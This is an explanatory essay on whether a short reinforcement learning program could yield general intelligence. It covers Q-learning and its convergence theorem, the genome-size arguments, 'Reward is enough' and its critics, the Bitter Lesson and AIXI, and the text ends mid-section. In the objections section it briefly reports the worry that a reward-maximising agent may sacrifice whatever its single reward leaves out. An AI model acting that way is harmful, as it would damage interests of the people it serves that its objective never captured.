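# What reinforcement learning needs beyond a short core algorithm to reach general intelligence

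## The core algorithm and what it takes for granted

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns what to do by trial and error, without being shown the right answer. The program acts, receives a number (the reward) that measures how well things went, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Researchers have used the method to train programs that play backgammon and Atari video games, and now use it to make large language models better at mathematics and programming.

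The rule at the centre of the method takes about ten lines of code, and some researchers think that general intelligence could rest on a program not much longer. People disagree about what "general intelligence" means. A working definition that fits this question is competence over a wide range of environments: a system has more of it the more kinds of situation it can learn to handle without a programmer rewriting it for each one. (Theorists have an exact version of this measure, which they need for their proofs about short programs.)

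A ten-line reinforcement learning algorithm relies heavily on assumptions about the world and what the agent can observe of it. A 1992 theorem lists most of these assumptions for Q-learning, the best-known such algorithm.

### Agents, rewards and values

The *agent* is the learner that makes the decisions, and the *environment* is everything it interacts with. By convention, anything the agent cannot change at will belongs to the environment. A robot's motors and battery are therefore part of the environment, as is whatever computes the reward. This convention matters a good deal when we ask how long the whole program is.

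At each time step, the environment is in some *state*, the agent picks an *action*, and the environment returns a reward and a new state. For a robot vacuum cleaner, the state might be its position and battery charge. The actions might be the four directions of travel plus "return to the dock", and the reward might be +1 for each patch of dirt it cleans and −10 for a flat battery. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state.

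The agent tries to maximise the *return*, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward counts for about a third as much if it comes ten steps later. Discounting also keeps the sum of rewards finite in a task that never ends. If each reward is at most 1, the return is at most 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9. Researchers call 1/(1 − γ) the effective horizon, which is roughly how many steps ahead the agent considers when choosing actions.

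A *value function* estimates expected return. V(s) gives the expected return from a state s. Q(s,a), which matters most below, gives the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following some policy. Q*(s,a) is the same quantity when the agent acts as well as possible from then on. An agent with the correct Q* doesn't need to plan ahead. It can take the action with the largest value in its current state, because those values already account for the rewards that follow.

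### Q-learning

The agent starts without Q* and has to estimate it from experience. Christopher Watkins devised Q-learning for this purpose in his 1989 Cambridge thesis. In its simplest form the agent keeps a table with one entry for each pair of a state and an action:

```
set Q(s, a) = 0 for every state s and action a
repeat for each episode:
    s = starting state
    repeat until the episode ends:
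        with small probability: a = a random action
        otherwise: a = the action with the largest Q(s, a)
        take action a; observe reward r and next state s'
        target = r + γ · (largest Q(s', ·)), or just r if the episode is over
        Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α · (target − Q(s, a))
        s = s'
```

An episode is one run of the task, such as one game. All the learning happens in the second-to-last line, which textbooks write as

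Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′,·) − Q(s,a)]

The quantity in square brackets is the *temporal-difference error*, or TD error. It is the difference between the old estimate and a slightly better-informed one, which adds the reward the agent has just received to the discounted value of the best action in the next state. The step size α (alpha) sets how far the entry moves towards the new estimate. The rule updates one estimate partly from another, which is called *bootstrapping*. It is also *off-policy* because it uses the best next action in the table whether or not the agent takes it, so the agent can learn about good behaviour while behaving partly at random.

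A three-cell corridor illustrates the rule. The agent starts in cell 1 and can move left or right, though moving left in cell 1 leaves it where it is. Moving right out of cell 3 ends the episode with a reward of 1, and every other move earns 0. Let α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, and suppose the agent happens to move right at every step.

In the first episode, the moves out of cells 1 and 2 change nothing, because the reward and all the entries ahead are 0. The move out of cell 3 has a target of 1, so its entry goes from 0 to 0.5. In the second episode, the move out of cell 2 leads to cell 3, whose entry is now 0.5. Its target is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so its entry moves halfway there, from 0 to 0.225. The entry for cell 3 then moves halfway from 0.5 to 1, which gives 0.75. The entry for cell 1 doesn't change until the third episode.

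| Entry for moving right | Start | After episode 1 | After episode 2 | After episode 3 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 3 (last) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 1 |
| Cell 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| Cell 1 (first) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.101 | 0.81 |

The limits match a calculation by hand, in which the reward of 1 is discounted once for each extra step. If the agent also tries moving left often enough, the entries for moving left settle at 0.81 in cell 3 and 0.729 in cells 1 and 2, always below the entry for moving right. The agent learns the correct policy without a map of the corridor, and nothing in the code is specific to corridors. Regehr and Ayoub (2021), in *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely*, point out that the method is so flexible because its update makes no direct use of the environment's transition probabilities. With the same ten lines of code,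 an agent would learn a different maze or a small card game.

### Neural networks and the policy gradient

Most modern agents replace the table with a neural network, which is a function with many adjustable numbers called weights. The network takes in numbers that describe the input. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and passes the sums through a simple non-linear function. The last layer produces the output, for example one value per action. Training usually works by *gradient descent*. The program measures the output's error, calculates how it would change if each weight rose slightly, and adjusts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. For example, a network that computes w × input with a single weight w = 1 outputs 2 for an input of 2. If the desired output is 6, the squared error falls at a rate of 16 per unit increase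 in w. With a step size of 0.05, w rises by 0.05 × 16 = 0.8 to 1.8, and the output rises to 3.6. Large networks adjust billions of weights at once in the same way.

A network can also represent the policy directly, without a table of values. Write π_θ(a|s) for the probability that a policy with weights θ takes action a in state s. The simplest *policy-gradient* rule is then

θ ← θ + α G ∇_θ log π_θ(a|s)

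where G is the return that followed the action. The symbol ∇_θ stands for the gradient, in this case the direction in which to change the weights so that the action just taken becomes more likely. The agent moves in that direction in proportion to how well things turned out. Take an agent with one weight, θ = 0, that goes right with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), or one half. If it goes right, earns a return of 1 and updates with α = 1, then θ becomes 0.5 and the probability of going right rises to about 0.62.

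G includes the effects of every later action and chance event, so the rule needs many episodes to average these out. *Actor-critic* methods reduce this noise by also learning a value function and replacing G with its TD error. Most methods for training language models with rewards belong to the policy-gradient family. The basic policy-gradient rule is no longer than Q-learning when written out, and its simplest guarantees are weaker because gradient ascent may reach only a local maximum.

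### The convergence theorem

Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the tabular rule finds the right answer. Their setting is a world with finitely many states and actions in which the next state and the reward depend, perhaps with some randomness, only on the current state and action. Mathematicians call this a finite Markov decision process. Rewards stay within some fixed bound, and the agent stores one number per state-action pair. Each step size lies between 0 and 1, and for every pair, counting only the steps on which the agent tries that pair,

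Σ α = ∞ and Σ α² < ∞.

Under these conditions every entry Q(s,a) converges to Q*(s,a) with probability 1.

The condition on the first sum means that the steps add up to enough movement to escape any bad starting value, and the condition on the second means that they shrink fast enough for random noise to die away. The sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, ... satisfies both and amounts to taking a plain average of everything seen so far. A constant step size of 0.5, as in the corridor, fails the second condition, but the values there still settle because nothing is random. If the final reward were 0 or 2 on the toss of a coin, the entry for cell 3 would never settle, because it would be at least 1 after every win and at most 1 after every loss.

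Regehr and Ayoub point out that requiring the first sum to be infinite also imposes the most demanding condition. Steps no larger than 1 can add up to infinity only if there are infinitely many of them, so the agent has to try every action in every state infinitely often. Watkins and Dayan concede that this may look strong, but add that no method could be sure of finding an optimal policy in this setting under a weaker condition.

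Watkins and Dayan's proof uses a card game that helps to explain the conditions. The agent writes each step of its life on a card (state, action, reward, next state, step size) and stacks the cards in order, with the newest on top. The bottom card holds the values that the table started with. To take action a in state s, a player goes down from the top until a card matches both, then tosses a coin that comes up heads with a probability equal to the step size on the card. On heads, the player collects the recorded reward, moves to the recorded next state and carries on with the cards below. On tails, the player throws the card away and keeps looking. Watkins and Dayan show that the best possible scores in this game are exactly the entries in the agent's table, and that the game comes to resemble the real world as the deck grows. Q-learning therefore exactly solves a world built from the agent's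 recorded experience. That world has no cards for actions the agent never tried, and if the real world changed partway through, it mixes cards from before and after the change.

The more common proof today relies on shrinking errors. Suppose every entry could be replaced at once by its expected target. If the worst entry was off by 8, then with γ = 0.9 no entry would be off by more than 7.2 afterwards, and repeating the operation would move all the entries towards a single solution. Q-learning updates one entry at a time, using one random sample in place of the expectation, and the decreasing step sizes deal with the resulting noise. *Reinforcement Learning: From Algorithms To Foundation Models* (2026) still states the theorem with essentially the conditions of 1992. There is little doubt about the mathematics, since Zhang (2025), in *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, has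 checked the convergence of Q-learning line by line with Lean 4, a program that verifies proofs.

### When the conditions fail

Watkins and Dayan described the algorithm as a primitive form of learning that could serve as "the basis of far more sophisticated devices". Most of what engineers later added makes up for some condition of the theorem that the real world does not meet.

**The algorithm stores one table entry for each state-action pair.** The corridor needs six entries, but backgammon has roughly 10²⁰ states, and an agent will never visit more than a tiny fraction of them. Besides the storage problem, updating one row of a table leaves every other row unchanged, so what the agent learns in one position doesn't help it in a nearly identical one. *Function approximation* addresses this by computing the values with a parameterised function, such as a neural network, so that similar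 states share what the agent learns, but it gives up the guarantee of convergence. Watkins and Dayan already warned that Q-learning may not converge correctly without a look-up table, and with networks the estimates can even grow without limit. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the theory of tables and linear functions as solid, but the convergence of deep reinforcement learning, which uses many-layered networks, as an open problem. Bista (2026), in a textbook also titled *Reinforcement Learning*, lists the belief that tabular convergence carries over to neural networks among the practical pitfalls.

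**A fully observed state.** Suppose a sign at the entrance of a building shows which of two doors hides a reward of 1, and the agent sees only the room it is in. By the time it reaches the doors, both cases look the same and share the same table entries. If each door is right half the time, both entries average out at 0.5, and more practice doesn't help. An agent that remembers the sign gets the reward every time. Real agents with cameras or text as input nearly always have this problem, so they need *memory* and a *representation*, an internal description of the situation computed from what they have observed.

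**The theorem assumes that the agent keeps trying every state-action pair forever.** The pseudocode meets this condition by occasionally taking a random action, which is often useless in practice. Suppose a task gives a reward only after the agent makes 30 correct two-way choices in a row, and any mistake sends it back to the start. Random behaviour succeeds about once in a billion attempts. Until then every reward is 0 and the table stays blank. Agents for such tasks need a deliberate method of *exploration*.

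**Suitable step sizes in a world that stays the same.** These two assumptions are linked because averaging out noise makes change harder to follow. Suppose an entry has averaged 1,000 rewards of 1, and the reward then drops to 0 for good. With the plain average, the entry is still 0.5 after another 1,000 visits. With a constant step size of 0.5, it falls to about 0.001 after ten visits, but it never settles when rewards are noisy. Practitioners mostly use step sizes that the theorem does not cover, and they tune them by hand or rescale the rewards and the data so that one setting works across tasks. *Continual learning*, the ability to keep learning as the world changes, is a separate problem, and networks add difficulties to it that tables do not have.

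The theorem also describes only where the entries end up after infinitely many steps, while someone training a real robot may have only a month. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) notes that the amount of experience Q-learning needs grows faster with the effective horizon than it does for methods that plan with a model of the environment. Moving γ from 0.9 to 0.99 stretches that horizon from 10 steps to 100, so the difference is likely to matter most in the long tasks that people care about. This is one argument for *world models*, which are learned predictors of what follows from an action. An agent can also get by with less experience if it reuses what it has. Watkins and Dayan saw that an agent could learn repeatedly from each step it remembers, but they noted that the more often it does so, the more its values fit the particular sample it has seen rather than the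 environment itself. *Pretraining* goes further by starting the agent with a network that has already learned from a large body of data.

### Three meanings of "short"

Someone who calls reinforcement learning simple may mean that its objective, its learning rule, or the whole program is short. The evidence for these claims differs a great deal, but people often switch between them.

The objective, to maximise the expected return, is short because the reward comes from outside the agent. The corridor's reward takes one line of code. A reward for mathematics may need a proof checker, and nobody has a complete program that computes one for good medical advice. A short objective can also be hard to achieve. "Win the game" describes the goal of both noughts and crosses and chess, but chess is much harder to play well.

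The learning rule is short, even in some famous large systems. Regehr and Ayoub describe variants of Q-learning as central to the deep Q-network, the program that learned to play Atari games at a superhuman level. But the rule was only one of several parts. Bista's chapter on the program has separate sections on the preparation of the screen images, the network, the store of past experience, and a second, slower copy of the network that steadies the targets. Someone had to design each of these before the agent could start to learn.

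The claim about general intelligence requires the whole program to be short. A sensible rule is to count everything that people must supply before the agent takes its first step. Weights that the agent learns for itself then don't count, but pretrained weights do, or at least the program and data that produced them do. A defender of short programs can reply that the pretraining program is also short and that its data are just more experience. That is fair, but it weakens the claim considerably, from "a short program is enough" to "a short program is enough given a very large record of what humans have written".

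In the small worlds that the theorem covers, all three claims hold for tabular Q-learning. It is a complete program, it is short, and it is general in the sense that the same code learns any such world. Outside those worlds, the dispute is over whether a short program could include or discover the supporting components, or whether people will have to keep building them one at a time.

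## Why some researchers expect a short program to be enough

John Carmack, a video game developer who started the AI company Keen Technologies in 2022, has estimated that a generally intelligent program would take "a few tens of thousands of lines of code", which one person could write. He gave the estimate in an early 2023 interview with Dallas Innovates, *John Carmack’s ‘Different Path’ to Artificial General Intelligence*. By his count, the Chrome browser has 20 to 30 million lines. He argues that nature already contains such a program. All of a person's DNA holds less than a gigabyte of information, and he estimates that about 40 megabytes of that describes the brain.

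### What the size of the genome shows

Human DNA has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each has four possibilities and so takes 2 bits to record, which makes the whole genome about 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. The 40 megabytes for the brain would be about 5% of that. The brain figure is much less certain than the genome figure, because many genes that help to build the brain also do other jobs in the body.

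Even if both numbers are right, they don't imply a program of only tens of thousands of lines. At perhaps 40 bytes per line, 30,000 lines come to 1.2 megabytes, while 40 megabytes is a million lines and the whole genome is about 19 million, nearly as long as Chrome. To reach his estimate from DNA, Carmack has to assume that an engineer could write the brain's share about thirty times more compactly. He says that it is "not tightly coded", which seems fair, since roughly half of human DNA consists of repeated sequences, but the factor of thirty is a guess. Existing AI programs are probably better evidence for the low figure. Carmack says that the code for systems such as the language model GPT-3 and the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold runs to thousands of lines, though he grants that it sits on top of a large framework of supporting software.

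The genome's size limits how much information parents can pass to a child through DNA, but that information could still have been very hard to find. A random 20-character password takes only 20 bytes to store and is practically impossible to guess. Natural selection needed hundreds of millions of years and an enormous number of animals to arrive at the human genome. Engineers can reason about what they are looking for, so they may need far fewer attempts, but even a short program could still take them a long time to find.

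DNA also needs a living cell to read it, much as a program needs a computer to run it, and the chemistry of a growing body does much of the construction. Carmack's estimate similarly omits the programming language and libraries, written by other people, that his lines of code would rely on. A fair comparison has to include this machinery for both DNA and code or exclude it for both.

A child also learns from experience. If she is awake for 5,000 hours a year and takes in only 100 useful bytes per second, she receives about 9 gigabytes in five years, more than ten times what her genome can hold. This data doesn't make the starting program longer, because she gathers it herself. But 40 megabytes could at most describe a newborn's brain, which can't yet do what people want from general intelligence.

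### A different reading of the same number

In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador starts from nearly the same figure but reaches a different conclusion, that the human genome can only contain rules for wiring the brain. The human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with more than 1,000 connections each, or about 10¹⁴ connections in total. Identifying one neuron among 10¹¹ takes about 37 bits, so listing the target of every connection would take about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, some 600,000 times what the genome can hold. The roundworm *C. elegans*, by contrast, has only 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, and its genome has room to specify every one. The simplest wiring rule Zador mentions would connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours, though he adds that this probably wouldn't produce a very interesting brain.

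All of this is compatible with Carmack's view, but he and Zador disagree about what the rules are for. Carmack sees a simple program that becomes intelligent when it runs at a very large scale. Zador thinks the rules mostly build circuits that work at birth or soon after, and that later learning is fast because these circuits leave the animal so little to learn.

Zador's evidence comes from animals. Spiders can hunt as soon as they are born, and a colt walks within hours. Closely related species of deer mice dig very different burrows, and a mouse raised by a foster mother of another species still digs the burrow of its biological parents. Often animals inherit only a framework. When young rats first explore outside the nest, some of their neurons immediately start to act as a map, each becoming active in a particular place, but which neuron goes with which place depends on the surroundings.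 Zador describes evolution as a slow outer loop and learning within a lifetime as a fast inner one. On this account, children can learn from so few examples without a brilliant learning algorithm because evolution has already provided most of what they need.

If Zador is right, the learning rule is a small part of what makes animals competent, and copying it alone would leave out most of what matters. But his evidence is strongest for old, specific behaviours like burrowing, whereas people have to learn skills like calculus. Two of Zador's other points support Carmack's view. He notes that the wiring of the visual cortex closely resembles that of the auditory cortex, which suggests that much of the brain repeats one general-purpose circuit. He also thinks that fitting everything into a small genome may favour generic rules that carry over to new problems.

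Zador also argued that only a machine structured much like a brain could match human abilities. This claim has held up less well. He wrote in 2019 that neural networks could not approach the language of a four-year-old, but language models have since done so without brain-like wiring. They needed pretraining on vast amounts of text, which arguably does for them what evolution does for animals. One large difference, which Zador pointed out for earlier pretrained networks, is that a pretrained network passes on most or all of its connections, while an animal passes on less than a gigabyte of rules.

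### "Reward is enough"

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) argues for a short objective. Its hypothesis is that perception, language, social skill and all the other abilities we associate with intelligence can be explained as means of getting reward. Its four authors, who include Richard Sutton, were all reinforcement learning researchers at DeepMind at the time.

Silver and colleagues give the example of a squirrel whose only goal is to reduce its hunger. It has to tell good nuts from bad ones, handle them, remember where it buried them, and mislead other squirrels that might steal them. The squirrel doesn't need a separate goal for memory or vision, because its environment makes hunger hard to satisfy without them. They then consider a more arbitrary reward, +1 for every round pebble collected. An agent that was very good at this would need to understand tides, use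 tools and vehicles, persuade people to help, and perhaps set up a company. They conclude that the choice of reward may not matter much as long as the environment is rich enough.

Silver and colleagues apply the same reasoning to general intelligence. They argue that a single sufficiently complex environment would be enough to produce it, because an agent living there for a long time would face so many different problems that even one goal, such as keeping a battery charged, could require flexible abilities.

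The argument so far describes what a successful agent would be like but doesn't show that anyone can build one. "Reward is enough" adds a separate conjecture that a powerful agent learning by trial and error in a rich environment will in practice develop these abilities. Its main example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go from a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, given only at the end of the game. Earlier researchers had treated openings, endgames and the shapes that stones form as separate problems. AlphaZero learned to handle all of them together, and the same method also worked for chess and the Japanese game shogi. But AlphaZero could plan with the exact rules of each game, whereas an agent in the outside world has to learn what its actions do.

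Silver and colleagues call their hypothesis "agnostic to the nature of the agent" and allow that a good agent may need algorithms that nobody has discovered. They don't guarantee how much experience learning will take, which they say depends on the algorithm and its built-in assumptions. They accept that some knowledge may have to be innate, since a newborn gazelle can't learn about lions by trial and error. The agent may also predict its observations, plan ahead or learn from watching others, if that helps it get reward.

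A million-line agent full of hand-made components would fit the hypothesis as well as ten lines of Q-learning would. In the task with 30 two-way choices in a row, the reward completely defines the right behaviour but doesn't help an agent find it.

### Objections to the reward hypothesis

Herbert Roitblat, a cognitive scientist, complained in a 2021 essay that the claim is so vague that it means almost nothing. Any solved problem is consistent with the idea that reward was enough to solve it. Silver and colleagues anticipate a version of this objection. They agree that one can produce any behaviour by choosing a reward specifically for it, such as rewarding an agent for each grammatical sentence, but they make the much stronger claim that abilities will emerge from ordinary rewards that nobody chose for the purpose. That claim could be false, but they set no threshold for a "powerful" agent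 or a "rich" environment, so a defender can explain away any failure by saying that the agent or the environment fell short. I think Roitblat is largely right about the hypothesis as a scientific prediction, but it can still be useful as a research strategy.

In a 2022 reply, *Scalar reward is not enough*, Peter Vamplew and colleagues object to the reward being a single number. They argue that people and animals pursue several objectives at once, and that an agent should keep these separate. For example, a household robot might have to choose between three plans. The first scores 10 for cleanliness and 0 for safety, the second scores 0 for cleanliness and 10 for safety, and the third scores 4 for both. Many owners would prefer the third. But if the reward is a weighted average of the two scores, then whatever the weights, the third plan gets 4 and at least one of the others gets 5 or more,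 so the robot never picks the third.

The best answer is that a single number can combine the two scores without averaging them. If the reward is the lower of the two scores, the balanced plan gets 4 and the others get 0. Silver and colleagues also say that one reward signal can represent trade-offs over time and different attitudes to risk. But someone has to choose the formula before training. If the owner later changes her mind, an agent that has learned only the combined value may need retraining, while one that has learned separate values could recombine them. Vamplew and colleagues also worry about safety, because an agent that maximises one number may sacrifice whatever that number leaves out. The reward hypothesis doesn't address this worry because it is about how capable an agent becomes, and a capable agent can still do harm.

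Vacslav Glukhov's 2022 paper *Reward is not enough* goes further and rejects the whole idea that intelligence is reward maximisation. It traces the idea to the economist's model of people as self-interested calculators and to behaviourism, the school of psychology that explained behaviour through rewards and punishments. In response to the comparison with behaviourism, Silver and colleagues say that their agents can build and use internal states, so they could have memories and plans. For building AI, it would also be enough if a reward-maximising agent developed the abilities we want, whether or not animals maximise reward. Glukhov's criticism has more force against the claim about natural intelligence, because an observer who picks the reward after seeing the behaviour can describe almost anything as maximisation.

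### The Bitter Lesson

Another argument comes from the history of AI. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) describes a pattern he sees in 70 years of research. Researchers build their own knowledge of a problem into a program, and it helps at first. Progress then levels off, and eventually a more general method overtakes the program by using far more computation. The chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. In a 1970s speech recognition competition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge about words and the human vocal tract. Go followed the same course as chess about 20 years later.

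Sutton's explanation is that computation keeps getting cheaper. Suppose its price halves every 18 months, and a team's expert knowledge improves its program as much as tripling its computing power would. A rival without that knowledge could afford three times as much computation on the same budget after about two years and five months, which is short compared with a research career. Sutton thinks search and learning are the two kinds of method that can keep using more computation. He advises researchers to build in only "meta-methods" that can discover the complexity of the world, because that complexity is endless and nobody could write it all down.

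This gives some support to the idea of a short program. If most of the lines in an AI system describe subject matter that the system could learn for itself, the rest should be shorter. But Sutton never says how short. In Sequoia's 2026 interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he says "You need fancy algorithms", provided that they scale with computation. His own research programme, the Alberta Plan of 2022, has 12 steps. He also sees no reason in principle why prior knowledge and learning should conflict, but says that people who were fond of prior knowledge have tended in practice to neglect learning.

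It is also hard to separate knowledge of a problem from a general method. Sutton's example from computer vision is a network that uses "only" convolution and a few similar assumptions. Convolution applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image, because a cat looks much the same on the left as on the right. Zador cites convolution as a success for built-in structure, inspired partly by the visual cortex. Both descriptions are accurate, because convolution takes very little code but builds in an important fact about the visual world that the network would otherwise have to learn.

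Chess and Go are also unusually favourable cases, because a faster computer can play more practice games and so gain more experience. A robot learning to cook gets one second of real experience per second, however many processors it has. Cheaper computation will help it learn more from that second, but someone still has to work out how, and many of the supporting components are meant to do this.

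Sutton thinks large language models illustrate his lesson in two ways. They improved enormously by applying more computation to internet text. But they also depend on what people have written, which is finite, and he expects this to eventually limit them.

### Learning without human data

Silver and Sutton developed that prediction in a paper on what they call the "Era of Experience". The April 2025 paper called for a move from training on human knowledge to systems that learn from their own experience, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*. The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round* reports that they expect experience to become the main source of improvement and eventually to far exceed the human data behind today's systems.

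Silver and colleagues had already given part of the reasoning in *Reward is enough*, where they wrote that a large record of squirrels collecting nuts is unlikely to show how to build a nut harvester. A system that only imitates has trouble going beyond its examples, whereas one that acts can try something new and see whether it works. This is a good argument against relying on imitation alone, but not against starting from human data, since an agent could imitate first and experiment afterwards. Silver and Sutton also propose more than the core algorithm, since their agents would have world models and would keep adapting over months or years.

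Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, is testing this idea. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*, reports that the London company dates from November 2025 and that Silver became a director in January 2026, after leaving DeepMind. In April 2026 it raised $1.1 billion, the largest first funding round in Europe to date, at a valuation of $5 billion. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, two of its investors, Huang and Lin, summarise the plan as "No pre-training. No imitation." The agent is supposed to discover everything from basic movement to new science through its own actions.

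Huang and Lin, who have money at stake, point to AlphaGo Zero as a precedent. This version of DeepMind's Go program learned without any human games, and they say its Elo rating rose from about 3,700 to over 5,000. A player rated 1,300 points lower than an opponent should win about one game in 1,800. AlphaGo Zero also had a new network design, so the whole gain can't be attributed to dropping human data. But AlphaGo Zero does show that superhuman play in a game with fixed rules and a clear winner doesn't require human examples.

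There is no comparable evidence yet for anything broader. FutureSearch's *How Long Will David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence Stay Dark?*, from the summer of 2026, found no papers, benchmark results or demonstrations from the company. Its median forecast for a first public result is February 2028, with an 80% range from February 2027 to June 2030. It considers games or simulated environments the most likely subject of that result, with a probability of 33%. On 7 September 2026, Constantin's *The Ineffable Intelligence cofounders who did not found it* still described the company as having no product. The company is less than a year old and its main computing cluster only started up in June, so the lack of results is little evidence about whether the approach works.

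Constantin reports that Silver's agents will learn inside simulated worlds, which is a problem for anyone who hopes the whole program will be short. In the Sequoia interview, Sutton calls any simulation of the world "microscopic" next to the real thing. Khurram Javed, who founded the company Oak Lab with him, asks how many engineers it takes to build one. If people have to write the simulated worlds, those worlds count as part of what people supply, even if the agent itself is only a few thousand lines long. Go largely avoids this problem because its rules fit on a page and the agent's opponent, a copy of itself, gets harder to beat as the agent improves. Nobody has yet found similarly short rules for a world in which an agent would need to learn physics or language.

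## What mathematics proves about short general learners

With unlimited computing time, a general learning agent would fit on one line. Marcus Hutter (2000) defined such an agent, which he later named AIXI, in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*. No computer can run it exactly, but its definition makes "simple" and "general" precise, and theorists have used it to work out what a short program can and can't do.

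### Measuring simplicity

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string of 0s and 1s is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million 1s has low complexity because a short loop prints it. A string recording a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity close to a million bits, because no program that prints it is much shorter than a list of the results.

The program has to run on some fixed *universal machine*, a computer that can imitate any other when given an interpreter. Switching to another universal machine changes every complexity by at most the length of an interpreter.

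No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. We can estimate it by running more and more programs and recording the length of the shortest one that has printed the string so far. This estimate can only fall, but we can't generally know when it has reached the true value, because a shorter program may still be running and there is no general test for whether it will ever finish. In practice, file compression programs give a rough upper estimate.

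### Predicting with every program at once

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff used this idea to define an ideal predictor. Suppose a universal machine runs a program chosen by tossing a coin for each bit. A particular program p of length ℓ(p) comes up with probability 2^(−ℓ(p)), so the chance that the output starts with the string x is

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over all programs p whose output starts with x.

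To predict the next bit, the predictor compares M for x followed by 0 with M for x followed by 1. Suppose the bits so far are 010101 and only two programs fit them. A 10-bit program alternates 0 and 1 forever, and a 15-bit program prints 010101 and then only 1s. The first has 2⁵ = 32 times the weight of the second, so the predictor gives 0 a probability of about 97%.

This predictor learns quickly. If a 1,000-bit program produces the sequence, the predictor makes at most 1,000 mistakes, however long the sequence goes on. This is because M gives every opening stretch of the sequence a probability of at least 2^(−1000). That probability is the product of the probabilities the predictor gave to each correct bit. Whenever the predictor guesses wrong, it gave the correct bit a probability of at most one half, so each mistake at least halves the product. The product starts at 1 and never falls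 below 2^(−1000), so it can be halved at most 1,000 times.

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) uses the same product to bound the squared errors and gives a similar result for sequences with random noise. Hutter considers sequence prediction solved, apart from the computation.

### AIXI term by term

AIXI adds actions and rewards to Solomonoff's predictor. At each step k the agent chooses an action aₖ and receives an observation oₖ and a reward rₖ, until its last step m. Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, writes the whole agent as

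aₖ := arg max_{aₖ} Σ_{oₖrₖ} … max_{aₘ} Σ_{oₘrₘ} [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ_{q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ} 2^(−ℓ(q))

It is easiest to read from right to left.

- Each q is a program that might be the environment, and U is the universal machine that runs it on the agent's actions. The last sum includes only programs that reproduce everything the agent has seen so far and then continue with one particular future. Each program counts 2^(−ℓ(q)), so a program one bit longer counts half as much.
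- The square bracket is the total reward that the agent would collect in that future.
- The other sums average over what the environment might return, and each "max" picks the best action for that point. They alternate because the agent will see the result of one action before it chooses the next.
- The "arg max" at the front selects the action that has the best average result.

Suppose going left always gives AIXI a reward of 1, and two programs fit the history. In the 10-bit program, going right gives 0. In the 12-bit program, it gives 3. The shorter program has four times the weight, so the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. With one step left, going right gives 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 on average, so AIXI goes left. With ten steps left, it could try going right once and then stick with whichever direction is better. That gives a total of 9 if the first program is correct and 30 if the second is, which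 averages 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 30 = 13.2. Always going left gives only 10, so AIXI goes right. AIXI therefore explores when it expects the information to increase its total reward, without needing a separate rule for exploration.

AIXI also doesn't need most of the conditions that tabular Q-learning does. It treats its entire history as the state, so it can remember a sign it passed an hour ago, and it doesn't need to visit any state twice. It assumes only that some program could simulate the environment.

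### What kind of optimality AIXI has

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-written by Hutter, states exactly how AIXI is optimal. No other agent gets a higher expected total reward on average over all computable environments, with simpler environments weighted more heavily in the proportions above. This follows almost directly from AIXI's definition, and it doesn't mean that AIXI does best in each environment.

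No agent can do well in every environment. Hutter (2003) describes two worlds in which the first action decides all later rewards. In one, action 0 leads to a reward of 1 forever and action 1 leads to no reward forever. In the other, the results are swapped, so whatever an agent does first, it fails completely in one of the two worlds.

Acting can also require far more trial and error than predicting. For example, if a lock has one correct code among 2³⁰ (about a billion), that code takes only about 30 bits to specify. A predictor would make at most 30 mistakes on a sequence with a 30-bit program, but it sees the right answer after every guess. An agent trying to open the lock learns only that each failed code was wrong, so in the worst case it has to try nearly every code.

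The same weighted average provides the exact measure of general intelligence that theorists use. Shane Legg and Hutter proposed it in 2007:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ.

Here K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, and V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of agent π in that environment, scaled between 0 and 1. An environment that takes 10 more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much. AIXI has the highest possible score by construction. The measure is as hard to compute as AIXI, so nobody can use it directly to grade a real system.

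### The choice of machine and the failure to explore

All of these weights depend on the choice of universal machine, which is much like the choice of a programming language. *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) illustrates this with a box that holds an apple, an orange or a carrot. If the code first separates vegetables from fruit, the carrot needs one bit and the others need two, so the carrot gets a probability of 1/2. If each object has its own letter in a three-letter alphabet, the carrot gets 1/3.

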